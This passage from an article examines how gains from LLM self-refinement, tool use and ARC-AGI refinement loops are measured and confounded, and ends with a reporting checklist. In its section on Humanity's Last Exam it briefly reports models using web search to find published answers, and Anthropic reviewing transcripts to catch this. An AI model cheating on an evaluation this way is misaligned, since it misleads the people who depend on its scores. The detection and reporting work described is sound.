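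The model drafts an answer and can then revise it up to four times. In self-refinement, it sees the question and its previous answer and decides when to stop. No step of this protocol runs code or calls a tool. In guided refinement, the next prompt also lists the checklist items that the previous answer failed.

| Model | First answer (%) | Fifth turn, unguided (%) | Fifth turn, guided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
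| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's unguided gain of 1.8 points amounts to 18 problems. By McNemar's test, the gain is significant only if revision changed the outcome on about 75 problems or fewer. Lee and colleagues report a loss of 0.1 points for DeepSeek-R1, although the scores they list differ by 0.2. Because the baseline is a single first answer, extra attempts alone might explain some of the gains, but the gains are so small that there is little to explain.

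The guided scores are far higher because the feedback comes from the grader. GPT-4.1 grades the next answer on the same items that the prompt has just listed, so this is an oracle condition in Kamoi and colleagues' scheme. The higher scores show that models can act on accurate criticism, but not that they can produce it themselves.

Lee and colleagues also gave two models the whole checklist without saying which items had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5 to 75.8 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B from 4.7 to 48.2. The researchers conclude that the models can refine but struggle to identify what needs fixing. But the gains could equally have come from telling the models what would be graded, since they hadn't seen the checklist when they wrote their drafts. Huang and colleagues' word-list task had the same weakness, and a clearer draft prompt beat refinement there. The natural control is a first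 draft written with the checklist in view.

In law, unguided refinement raised Claude Opus 4.1's score by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0, while in science and mathematics the leading reasoning models' scores changed by between −1.2 and +2.5 points. Claude's gain amounts to only about 11 problems, and it is the largest among the many models and domains tested.

### Free-form criticism and explicit checks

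*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, May 2026) tested Self-Refine on M3ToolEval, a benchmark where the model writes a program that calls several documented tools. Self-Refine had up to five rounds, and no code ran during them, so the model had to judge its program by reading it. The harness ran only the finished program to grade it, and did the same for the single-pass baseline, so execution can't explain a difference between the two conditions.

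Self-Refine scored 3 to 6 points below a single pass on all five OpenAI and Anthropic models, and 21 points above it on the two open-weight models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.6-27B. Those two gains raised the average over all seven models from 62 to 64 per cent, despite the losses on the other five.

| Method | Five OpenAI and Anthropic models (%) | Two open-weight models (%) | All seven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
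| Single pass | 67.2 | 48.0 | 62 |
| Self-Refine | 62.6 | 69.0 | 64 |
| Best of five programs, by the model's own rating | 65.6 | 52.0 | 62 |
| Self-Debug, which runs code between rounds | 75.4 | 70.5 | 74 |
| Best of five programs, by a task-specific checklist | 75.8 | 50.5 | 69 |
| RubricRefine | 86.0 | 84.5 | 86 |

Choosing the best of five programs added only 4 points, so extra attempts account for little of the open-weight models' gain. Most of that gain must have come from the criticism or the instructions that came with it.

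RubricRefine, LeVine and colleagues' own method, also runs no code before the final program. The model turns the task and the tools' documentation into a list of specific requirements, checks its program against them and fixes what fails. In one example, the draft passed "-pool" to a hotel-booking tool to mean a hotel without a pool. The call would have run without an error, but the model rejected it for using an undocumented value. LeVine and colleagues attribute RubricRefine's lead over Self-Debug to catching faults of this kind.

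Using a similar checklist to choose among five programs scored 69 per cent, so neither extra attempts nor better selection explains the 86 per cent. Part of the gain could still come from telling the model more clearly what a correct program needs. A single pass with the checklist in the prompt would test this. LeVine and colleagues also report that the method didn't help on API-Bank, where most tasks need one tool call, and that its advantage reversed when the documentation gave the wrong parameter names.

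### Drafts that the grader can't read

A refinement gain can appear even when no code is run and the answer doesn't change. Suppose a model correctly calculates that the school's pens cost 2,042.40 but reaches its length limit before writing the final line in the required form. The grader finds no answer and marks the draft wrong. When the model revises, it repeats the total in the required form, and the score goes up.

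Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the total change in accuracy to measure this effect:

total change = change where both answers are readable + right answers gained from unreadable drafts − right drafts followed by unreadable revisions

The experiments covered Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Gemma-4-12B, with no outside feedback, in 29 combinations of model, task and prompt. In the 12 combinations where at least 5 per cent of drafts were unreadable, the two format terms together outweighed the change in readable answers (p = 0.002). Changing the prompts and length limits could reverse the result. Unreadable revisions made refinement look harmful with one set of prompts, while unreadable drafts made it look helpful with another.

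An unreadable draft may also have contained a wrong answer that the model then corrected. To check this, Chen and colleagues kept the draft's reasoning and forced the model to finish it with a readable answer, such as one permitted letter for a multiple-choice question. Across 14 combinations, this removed a median of 71 per cent of the gap between the total change and the change in readable answers. The test is imperfect because the model has to generate a new ending, but it suggests that format explains most of the gap.

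The researchers also tested two much larger models, Hy3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Accuracy rose by up to 27.5 points, but the net change among readable pairs was zero in all five comparisons. Four of the five had too many unreadable answers to meet the researchers' standard for inclusion, so the results tell us more about the risks of such measurements than about large models.

The same problem could explain the large gain that Zhang recorded for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. That gain was unusual. Across 29 open-weight models without tools or labels, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The results were worst on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases. Zhang also gave 11 models five different revision instructions for the same BoolQ drafts. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutrally worded one lowered it the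 least.

### Restating the task before solving it again

Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, a paper from February 2026, replaced criticism of the draft with a description of the task. In their method, Self-Thought, the model extracts the key facts, the constraints, a more general version of the problem and the form the answer should take. It then uses this template to write a new solution. These are the average scores on five tasks after one round:

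| Model | Draft (%) | Self-Refine (%) | Self-Thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 25 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 36 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 73 | 70 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 61 | 72 |

In one example, GPT-4o-mini had to find the chance that a lottery player who has matched at least two of four numbers has matched all four. Its draft counted 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 winning outcomes because it ignored the numbers that don't match. After restating the task, it corrected its reasoning in words and counted 6 × 15 + 4 × 6 + 1 = 115, which gave the right answer.

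Code may have run elsewhere, since the template includes a section headed "Python transformation" and the next prompt allows for solutions that involve code. Wan and colleagues don't say whether anyone ran such code. In their printed examples, the inputs are only listed as variables, and the problem is then solved in words.

The omission matters most for the Game of 24, where GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 38.8 to 87.8 per cent, because a program run in an interpreter can solve these puzzles by searching the possible combinations. In *Buffer of Thoughts*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 solved 11.0 per cent of them with a chain of thought, 64.0 per cent with PAL and 82.4 per cent with a stored template that it turned into a search program. Wan and colleagues' result on this task therefore isn't confirmed evidence of refinement without code execution.

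The template's instruction to submit the expression that makes 24 may also have helped. In another printed example, GPT-4o-mini's draft gave "24" as its final answer instead of the expression. The expression in that draft was wrong, but even a correct one might have failed with "24" as the final answer.

Wan and colleagues controlled for extra attempts by taking a majority vote over three or five answers, and Self-Thought generally matched or beat the vote. This comparison favours Self-Thought, however, because five rounds of it take 11 model calls and the largest vote takes five. A better control used a similar number of calls but replaced the template with an ordinary summary, and it showed that the template's content mattered. GPT-4o-mini scored 26.5 per cent on the Game of 24 and 57.5 per cent on a word-sorting task with the summary, against 87.8 and 100 per cent with the template.

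That content may have helped the model solve the problem again instead of correcting its draft. The algorithm passes the draft to the final step, but the printed prompt for that step has slots only for the template and the question. Some of the gains are also small. The two AIME competition sets have 30 problems each, so o3-mini's gain of 6.7 points on each means it solved two more problems per set.

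A variant called Distil-Thought gave smaller models a template from GPT-4o-mini and raised Llama-3.3-70B's average from 28 to 62 per cent. The researchers drew the template from cases that GPT-4o-mini had successfully corrected, and they needed the right answers to identify those cases. The gain shows that a good template can transfer between models, but it isn't self-refinement.

### Answers that a model can check by reading

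Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the model has to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. To check a proposed solution, it only has to go through the clauses. Stav and colleagues had five models solve such problems and then look at their answers again, with no tools, labels or human feedback:

| Model | First answer (%) | Revised answer (%) |
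|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100.0 |

Mistral Large fixed half of its wrong answers and broke only 6 per cent of its right ones. A second attempt that ignored the first would, on average, score no better, so an extra attempt alone can't explain a 30-point gain. The gain could come from an extra attempt combined with a reliable check, if Mistral Large recognised that an answer was wrong and started again without learning anything from the mistake. Stav and colleagues compared refinement with a single answer, so their experiment can't show whether the model learned from its mistakes or just started again. Either way, the models judged their answers far better than GPT-4 did in 2023, when it failed to recognise any of its correct graph colourings.

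The advantage extended beyond SAT. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily a solver could verify the answers to each BBEH sub-task. Refinement gains tended to be larger on sub-tasks with higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.65). The word game Codenames, by contrast, has no clear test of a good clue. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell.

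Madaan and colleagues (2023) reported their largest gains on writing tasks. In figures that Wan and colleagues reprint, GPT-4's score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6 per cent with refinement. These scores are shares of a head-to-head comparison, in which judges preferred the refined response about three times as often as the draft. If refinement had made no difference, each would have scored 50, so the apparent gain of 49.2 points is twice the refined responses' margin above an even split. Madaan and colleagues also compared a refined output with four separate drafts at once, and people still preferred the refined one, so extra attempts probably don't explain the whole preference.

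### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also train a model to revise well. SCoRe, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts and rewarded correct revisions. The training needed correct answers, but the model didn't receive them during the test.

Before Kumar and colleagues trained it, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6 per cent on the MATH competition problems with its first answers and 41.4 per cent after revising them. After training, it scored 60.0 per cent and then 64.4. The 15.6-point improvement they report is the difference between losing 11.2 points through revision and gaining 4.4. Most of that improvement came from stopping the model from making its answers worse, and revision adds only 4.4 points for a user of the trained model. Training raised the score on first answers by more, 7.4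 points.

They also tested whether extra attempts helped as much as revision. Voting among 32 independent answers per problem added 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers and revising each once added 10.5. Both conditions produced 32 answers, so extra attempts can't explain the difference.

Later systems have a mixed record on new tasks. Wan and colleagues tested three small systems over five rounds of revision. SuperCorrect, which learns from a larger model's corrections, improved from four problems solved to six on AIME 2024 and from one to five on AIME 2025. S²R, which uses reinforcement learning, ended with the same number solved on AIME 2024 and one fewer on AIME 2025, and its score on the Game of 24 fell from 20.4 to 6.1 per cent. STaSC, which trains on the model's own revisions, fell from three problems solved to none on AIME 2024. Wan and colleagues were testing rivals to their own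 method on tasks that the systems' training did not always cover, so the failures mainly show that trained revision may not transfer to new tasks.

### Proofs in ordinary language

A written proof gives the model much more to check than a final number does. In 2025, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a pipeline for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A model wrote a proof and improved it, and then the same model, given a separate prompt, reported errors and gaps. The model revised the proof, and the pipeline accepted it only after it had passed repeated checks. The model did this checking by reading the prose, without an interpreter or a formal proof system.

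The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. The baseline scores were 31.6, 21.4 and 38.1 per cent, even with the best of 32 attempts selected, so a few more tries are a poor explanation for the gain. But one run of the pipeline can use many long calls, and the comparison didn't equalise total computation. The prompts also included detailed instructions to be rigorous, and six problems are too few for a precise estimate.

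DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, adds training to this approach. DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in proofs, then used it to reward another for writing sound proofs and assessing them honestly. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students. For its best results, it generated many proofs, checked each one repeatedly and refined the most promising. Because the scores reflect checking, rewriting and a large search combined, they don't show how much the rewriting added.

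### Revision inside a single answer

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they often check and revise their work in it. The harness counts all of this as one draft, and by the time it prompts for a revision, the model may already have made the corrections it can. A small gain from the outer loop is then weak evidence about whether revision helps, because the first score already includes the benefit of those earlier corrections.

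DeepSeek-R1's behaviour on RefineBench fits this account. When asked to refine its answer, the model briefly reviewed it instead of making a second serious attempt. Lee and colleagues searched the model's reasoning for words that signal checking or a change of approach, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The model used them heavily in the first turn and much less afterwards, and the length of its reasoning fell by 69.7 per cent. On one probability problem, it tried several approaches in the first turn, but by the third it was mostly confirming that the solution looked consistent.

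A tight length limit can make refinement look more useful than it is. In Zhang's GSM8K test of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, about half of the drafts hit the limit, and the revision prompt gave the model another 1,024 reasoning tokens. The model could therefore have corrected an answer simply by finishing its original calculation, and a higher limit on the draft might have produced the same answer.

For reasoning models, a fair baseline is a single answer that uses as many reasoning tokens as the draft, feedback and revision combined. If the three-step process still does better, the separate feedback step has added something that longer reasoning didn't. The experimenter also has to turn off any interpreter the model can use while reasoning, or the "draft" may already include both revision and code execution. The strongest models in these recent tests, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are already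 weaker than the best models of late 2026, and stronger first answers leave less for revision to fix.

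## Reporting gains from prompts and tools fairly

When a model scores higher with a new prompt, memory setting or search tool, the gain is the combined effect of every difference between the two conditions, as it is with refinement. If three things changed at once, a claim about one of them needs another comparison in which only that one changes.

A system claim is that one complete setup solves more problems than another, while a method claim is that a particular step causes the gain. The system claim may be enough for someone choosing between two products, but anyone who wants to copy one step into a different product needs the method claim, which takes more evidence.

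OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) is an example of a system claim. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, and the score compares the number of actions taken with a human baseline. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead, the score rose to 38.3 per cent and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

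The model and the games were the same, and extra output can't explain the gain. But the 25-point gain is the combined effect of both settings. OpenAI gives plausible reasons why each one helped but reports no score for either alone, so a developer who could use only one wouldn't know which to choose. Neither setting runs code, so even a comparison with matching tools can be badly confounded.

Strands Agents, which publishes an agent harness, reported a larger gap on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the Strands harness, against an existing score of 30.16 per cent. The developers concluded that a lot of intelligence is wasted without a harness. Alternatively, the harness may solve part of the tasks itself, and we can't tell which explanation is right from two overall scores.

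### Scores with and without tools

On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields, developers often report one score for the model alone and another for the model with tools. Claude Mythos Preview, introduced in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), scored 56.8 per cent without tools and 64.7 per cent with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of the model's evaluation.

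This is much better than a single unlabelled score, but "with tools" covers several capabilities. Claude could search the web, fetch pages, run code and call tools from within programs. The harness also compacted its context every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million. The 7.9-point gain reflects all of these combined, so the two scores don't show how much came from running code. On questions of fact, search could easily account for most of the gain, as it did for CRITIC.

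Comparing tool gains between companies is even harder. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 at 42.7 per cent without tools and 60.0 with them, a gain of 17.3 points, and notes that DeepSeek's model card doesn't specify the tools. DeepSeek's model may use tools better than Claude, lack more of what tools provide, or have had different tools. Another entry on the same page describes much the same tools as Claude had, but with a limit of 1 million tokens instead of Claude's 3 million.

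According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, the official leaderboard focuses on models without tools, and people often confuse scores on the full set with scores on its text-only questions, which tend to be higher. A system with tools tested on the text-only questions could therefore outscore a model without tools tested on the full set, even if it reasons no better.

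Web search also lets a model find published answers. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked known sources of these answers, had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, review every transcript, and counted confirmed cases of cheating as wrong answers. Earlier in the year, Anthropic (2026) had lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent after a better detection method flagged three more cases of cheating. The three questions accounted for only 0.12 points, but Anthropic couldn't have corrected the score without saved transcripts.

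Tools, like revision, can raise average accuracy and still turn some correct answers into wrong ones. *ReVision* (November 2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B on 11,572 questions about images, with and without web search, page visits and Python. The tools raised accuracy on all six benchmarks, but the model got some questions wrong with tools that it had answered correctly without them. In one case, evidence from the web led it to abandon a correct answer based on the image. Some reversals would also occur by chance between two runs without tools.

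### More right answers and weaker solutions

Competition mathematics allows a cleaner test, because a Python interpreter can be the only tool. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems, with and without the interpreter. They chose problems that a language-model judge had classified as ones where Python would be useful but not sufficient. Megagon Labs, their employer, says that ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, accepted the study.

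They also compared how well each model reasoned in the two conditions, using only solutions with correct final answers. GPT-5 read two solutions by the same model in random order and chose the one with fewer errors of logic, assumption, strategy or algebra.

| Model | Correct without Python (%) | Correct with Python (%) | Change (points) | Comparisons won without Python (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
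| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | −1.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | +2.4 | 54.4 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | +19.3 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | +4.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | +0.8 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | +0.3 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | +12.5 | 41.3 |

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues summarise their results as an accuracy gain of up to 19.3 points with the tool, while models without it won "up to 41.5% more often". These figures come from different models. The 19.3-point gain is for o4-mini, and the judge slightly preferred its solutions with Python. The 41.5 per cent is for GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell with Python. It is also a relative figure, based on win rates of 58.6 per cent without Python and 41.4 per cent with it, which are 17.2 points apart.

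No model in the study gained 19 points and reasoned much worse, though a reader who sees the two numbers in one sentence could imagine one that did. The two models with the largest gains in accuracy, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, were the only ones whose solutions with Python won more often than those without it. The other five gained an average of only 1.3 points, and their solutions without Python won more often. GPT-5 comes closest to the pattern in the summary, since its accuracy rose by 4.4 points but its solutions with Python lost the comparisons 56 to 44.

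There is other evidence that Python changed the solutions. Solutions written with Python left out slightly more of the reference solutions' steps (48.8 per cent on average, against 46.2 without it), although a solution that takes a different valid route would also miss steps. Arithmetic errors became less common and logic errors more common. In 54.3 per cent of the solutions that looked most suspicious, the researchers found that the model had used code output in place of an argument, for instance by testing many cases instead of proving the general case.

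The gap in reasoning quality also tended to widen as a model made more tool calls. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues take this as a sign that heavier tool use makes reasoning worse. But harder problems probably lead to more calls and may also be harder to explain well with a tool available. Limiting the calls on the same problems would test whether the calls themselves make reasoning worse.

Their attempt to fix the problem with a prompt shows how easily baselines get mixed up. They told GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as hints, and reported that its win rate improved from 45.6 to 52.7 per cent. The first figure comes from comparing ordinary solutions with Python against solutions without it, while the second comes from comparing the newly prompted solutions against the ordinary ones with Python. The baseline for 52.7 is therefore an even split of 50, and the improvement is much smaller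 than it looks. Accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 per cent.

A model that becomes more accurate when given a code interpreter isn't necessarily reasoning better, even if nothing else changed. To support a claim of better reasoning, a refinement study has to examine the model's solutions as well as its answers.

### Refinement loops on ARC-AGI

Recent work on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 combines code execution and revision most closely. Each puzzle in these benchmarks has a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate an unstated rule, and the solver gets two attempts to apply that rule to a new grid.

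In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) called refinement loops the defining theme of the year's work on the ARC benchmark. In a typical loop, the model writes a program, the harness runs it on the example grids, and the model revises it if the outputs don't match. The example outputs aren't oracle labels, because every solver receives them as part of the puzzle. A program that reproduces all of them can still fail on the puzzle's test grid.

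One such loop, built by the company Poetiq and verified by the ARC Prize organisers, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. The organisers publish these costs and list such systems in a separate leaderboard category, which makes the claim about the system as a whole fair. The scores don't show how much of the 23-point gain came from running programs, revising them or making extra attempts.

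Other companies have published high scores for whole systems. Imbue (2026) reported 95 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a loop that evolves programs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Symbolica (2026) reported 85.28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 in an agent framework with a persistent Python session. Imbue described its result for Kimi K2.5 as a 2.8-fold improvement. Ratios like this need the original scores beside them, because the same gain in points gives a larger ratio when the baseline is lower.

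Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, kept the same evolutionary design but replaced the Python functions with instructions in English, and the score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 53.6 to 79.6 per cent. The model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Grok-4, according to Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of code from that of iteration. The result shows that a loop can do well without Python solutions, but not that English works better.

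#### Programs in every condition

*Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates the effect of revision from that of code execution. In every condition, the models wrote programs in Prolog, a language based on logical rules, and the harness ran them, so only the revision method changed. In the middle condition below, the model received failed outputs and error messages. In the last, it also received a trace of the steps that led to each result and a procedure for finding the faulty step.

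| Model | First programs (%) | Revised with execution feedback (%) | Revised with feedback and traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.03 | 49.17 | 56.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.11 | 43.33 | 53.33 |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the gain splits like this:

56.67 − 34.03 = (49.17 − 34.03) + (56.67 − 49.17)

22.64 = 15.14 + 7.50

In Qiu and colleagues' ARC-AGI-2 results, ordinary execution feedback accompanied two-thirds of the gain for Gemini 3 Flash and 55 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. These results don't support the claim in their introduction that the gains come mainly from revision guided by the traces.

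Access to an interpreter explains none of these gains, since programs ran in every condition. Extra attempts might explain some of them, because revision gave each run up to nine more rounds. A condition that used those rounds to write new programs from scratch would have tested this. The effect of the traces is better isolated, since both kinds of revision had the same limit on rounds. That effect was 9 of the 120 puzzles for Gemini 3 Flash and 12 for Gemini 3 Pro, though it also includes any effect of the fault-finding procedure.

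Qiu and colleagues also tested a set of pattern puzzles called I-RAVEN-X, on which the traces look far more powerful if the baseline is the Prolog loop without them. Prolog programs scored 34.0 per cent at first, 39.6 after revision with execution feedback and 88.6 with traces as well. Python programs revised with execution feedback alone scored 81.6 per cent. The finished system therefore beat the Prolog loop by 49 points but the Python loop by only 7. The Python loop is the better baseline for someone deciding whether to adopt the system.

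The same study shows how ratios can mislead. Qwen3-Max tripled its score on ARC-AGI-2, from 0.83 to 2.50 per cent, by solving three puzzles instead of one. GPT-5.5 improved from 85.00 to 98.33 per cent, a ratio of less than 1.2, but it solved 16 of the 18 puzzles it had missed.

#### Taking the harness apart

Moghe and Chin removed components from a harness for DeepSeek V3.2. In the harness, several agents describe the pattern in words, then another agent writes a program, tests it on the examples and revises it. This process scored 57.5 per cent on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 30.0 per cent for a chain of thought and 15.5 per cent for a single direct attempt.

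Moghe and Chin's system, which tested and revised its programs, scored 27.5 points higher than a chain of thought. But turning off revision based on the example grids lowered the score by only 0.75 points, or three puzzles. Removing a scratchpad that let the programming agent think between steps lowered it by 5.75 points. The harness also ran programs on the examples to choose among candidates, which may have provided much of the gain that would otherwise have come from revision.

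Iteration helped more in a second version of the harness, which could go back and look for a new pattern when a program kept failing, rather than just repairing the code. This version raised the score to 67.25 per cent and the cost from $0.25 to $0.62 per puzzle. The 95 per cent interval for the gain in score was 6.5 to 13.25 points.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, took apart an agent of his own for ARC-AGI-3. The first version of the new agent had to keep a written description of how each game worked. The next also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. Rodionov then added prompts to simplify the program, and finally tools for checking it against everything the agent had observed. These are the average scores on 25 games:

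| Model and reasoning effort | Description (%) | With a program (%) | With simplification (%) | With checking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

The full version always scored highest, though sometimes by less than a point, and it used considerably more resources. Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings. Each agent played each game only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

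Every version in Rodionov's experiment could run Python at any time, so the comparisons test the requirement to maintain a program, not access to code. The last version also came with templates and a fixed structure for the program, so Rodionov attributes its lead to the whole package rather than to checking alone. This wording is easy to adopt and prevents the most likely misreading.

Controls can be expensive. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, combined up to 29 separate attempts in text, images and code, and scored 72.9 per cent on non-public puzzles. A full run on the public puzzles cost about $2,400. Land lists several experiments that were too expensive to run, including the one most relevant here, which would have compared independent attempts with successive revisions using the same computation. Land nevertheless states in the abstract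 that iterative refinement systematically made performance worse. This was observed during development and may well be true, but without the controlled comparison it is less well supported than the finished system's score.

### Which baseline is realistic

People who build products can object that a baseline without tools is artificial. Their models have an interpreter, so they don't need to know how the models would do without one. OpenAI similarly recommends evaluating its models with harness settings that match the way people use them. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 instead chose a simple harness without tools, to expose the models' weaknesses and compare them on equal terms.

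The objection that a baseline without tools is artificial is a good reason to give tools to both the baseline and the refined system. If the product will always have an interpreter, the right baseline is the same model with the interpreter and no refinement. Against that baseline, refinement adds 4 points in the earlier invented experiment. A team that reported 16 would be using the artificial baseline without tools.

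The baseline should also let the model use its tools as it does by default, including to repair its own code before it answers. Blocking this in the baseline will exaggerate what the self-refinement loop adds.

Scores without tools still matter where tools aren't available. For the official run of Land's solver, the ARC Prize used an OpenAI privacy mode that disabled tool calls. The models wrote each program without being able to test and repair it, and the harness then ran it. The score was about 3 points lower than on the public puzzles, but this drop doesn't measure the value of the tool, because the puzzles were different and many requests failed. Anyone who uses the same privacy mode still needs to know how the system performs under it.

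### A reporting checklist

A short description of both conditions would have prevented many of the misreadings in this field, such as the later table that listed Self-Refine's Python drafts as chains of thought. Authors should give these details for the baseline as well as for the new system:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Tools by stage | Which tools the model or harness could use for drafting, feedback, revision, selection and grading, and how often each one ran |
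| Calls and tokens | Model calls, tokens read and tokens generated per question, including hidden reasoning, and the total cost |
| Stopping rule | What ends the loop, the maximum number of rounds and which answer the harness returns |
| Use of labels | Whether correct answers or the grader's tests influenced any step before grading |
| Prompts | The full text for every stage, with worked examples, sampling settings and any instructions about tools |
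| Grading code | How the grader extracts an answer, whether it evaluates expressions or runs programs, and how many answers it couldn't read |
| Logs | Raw responses, tool calls and tool results for each question, with the scores before and after revision |
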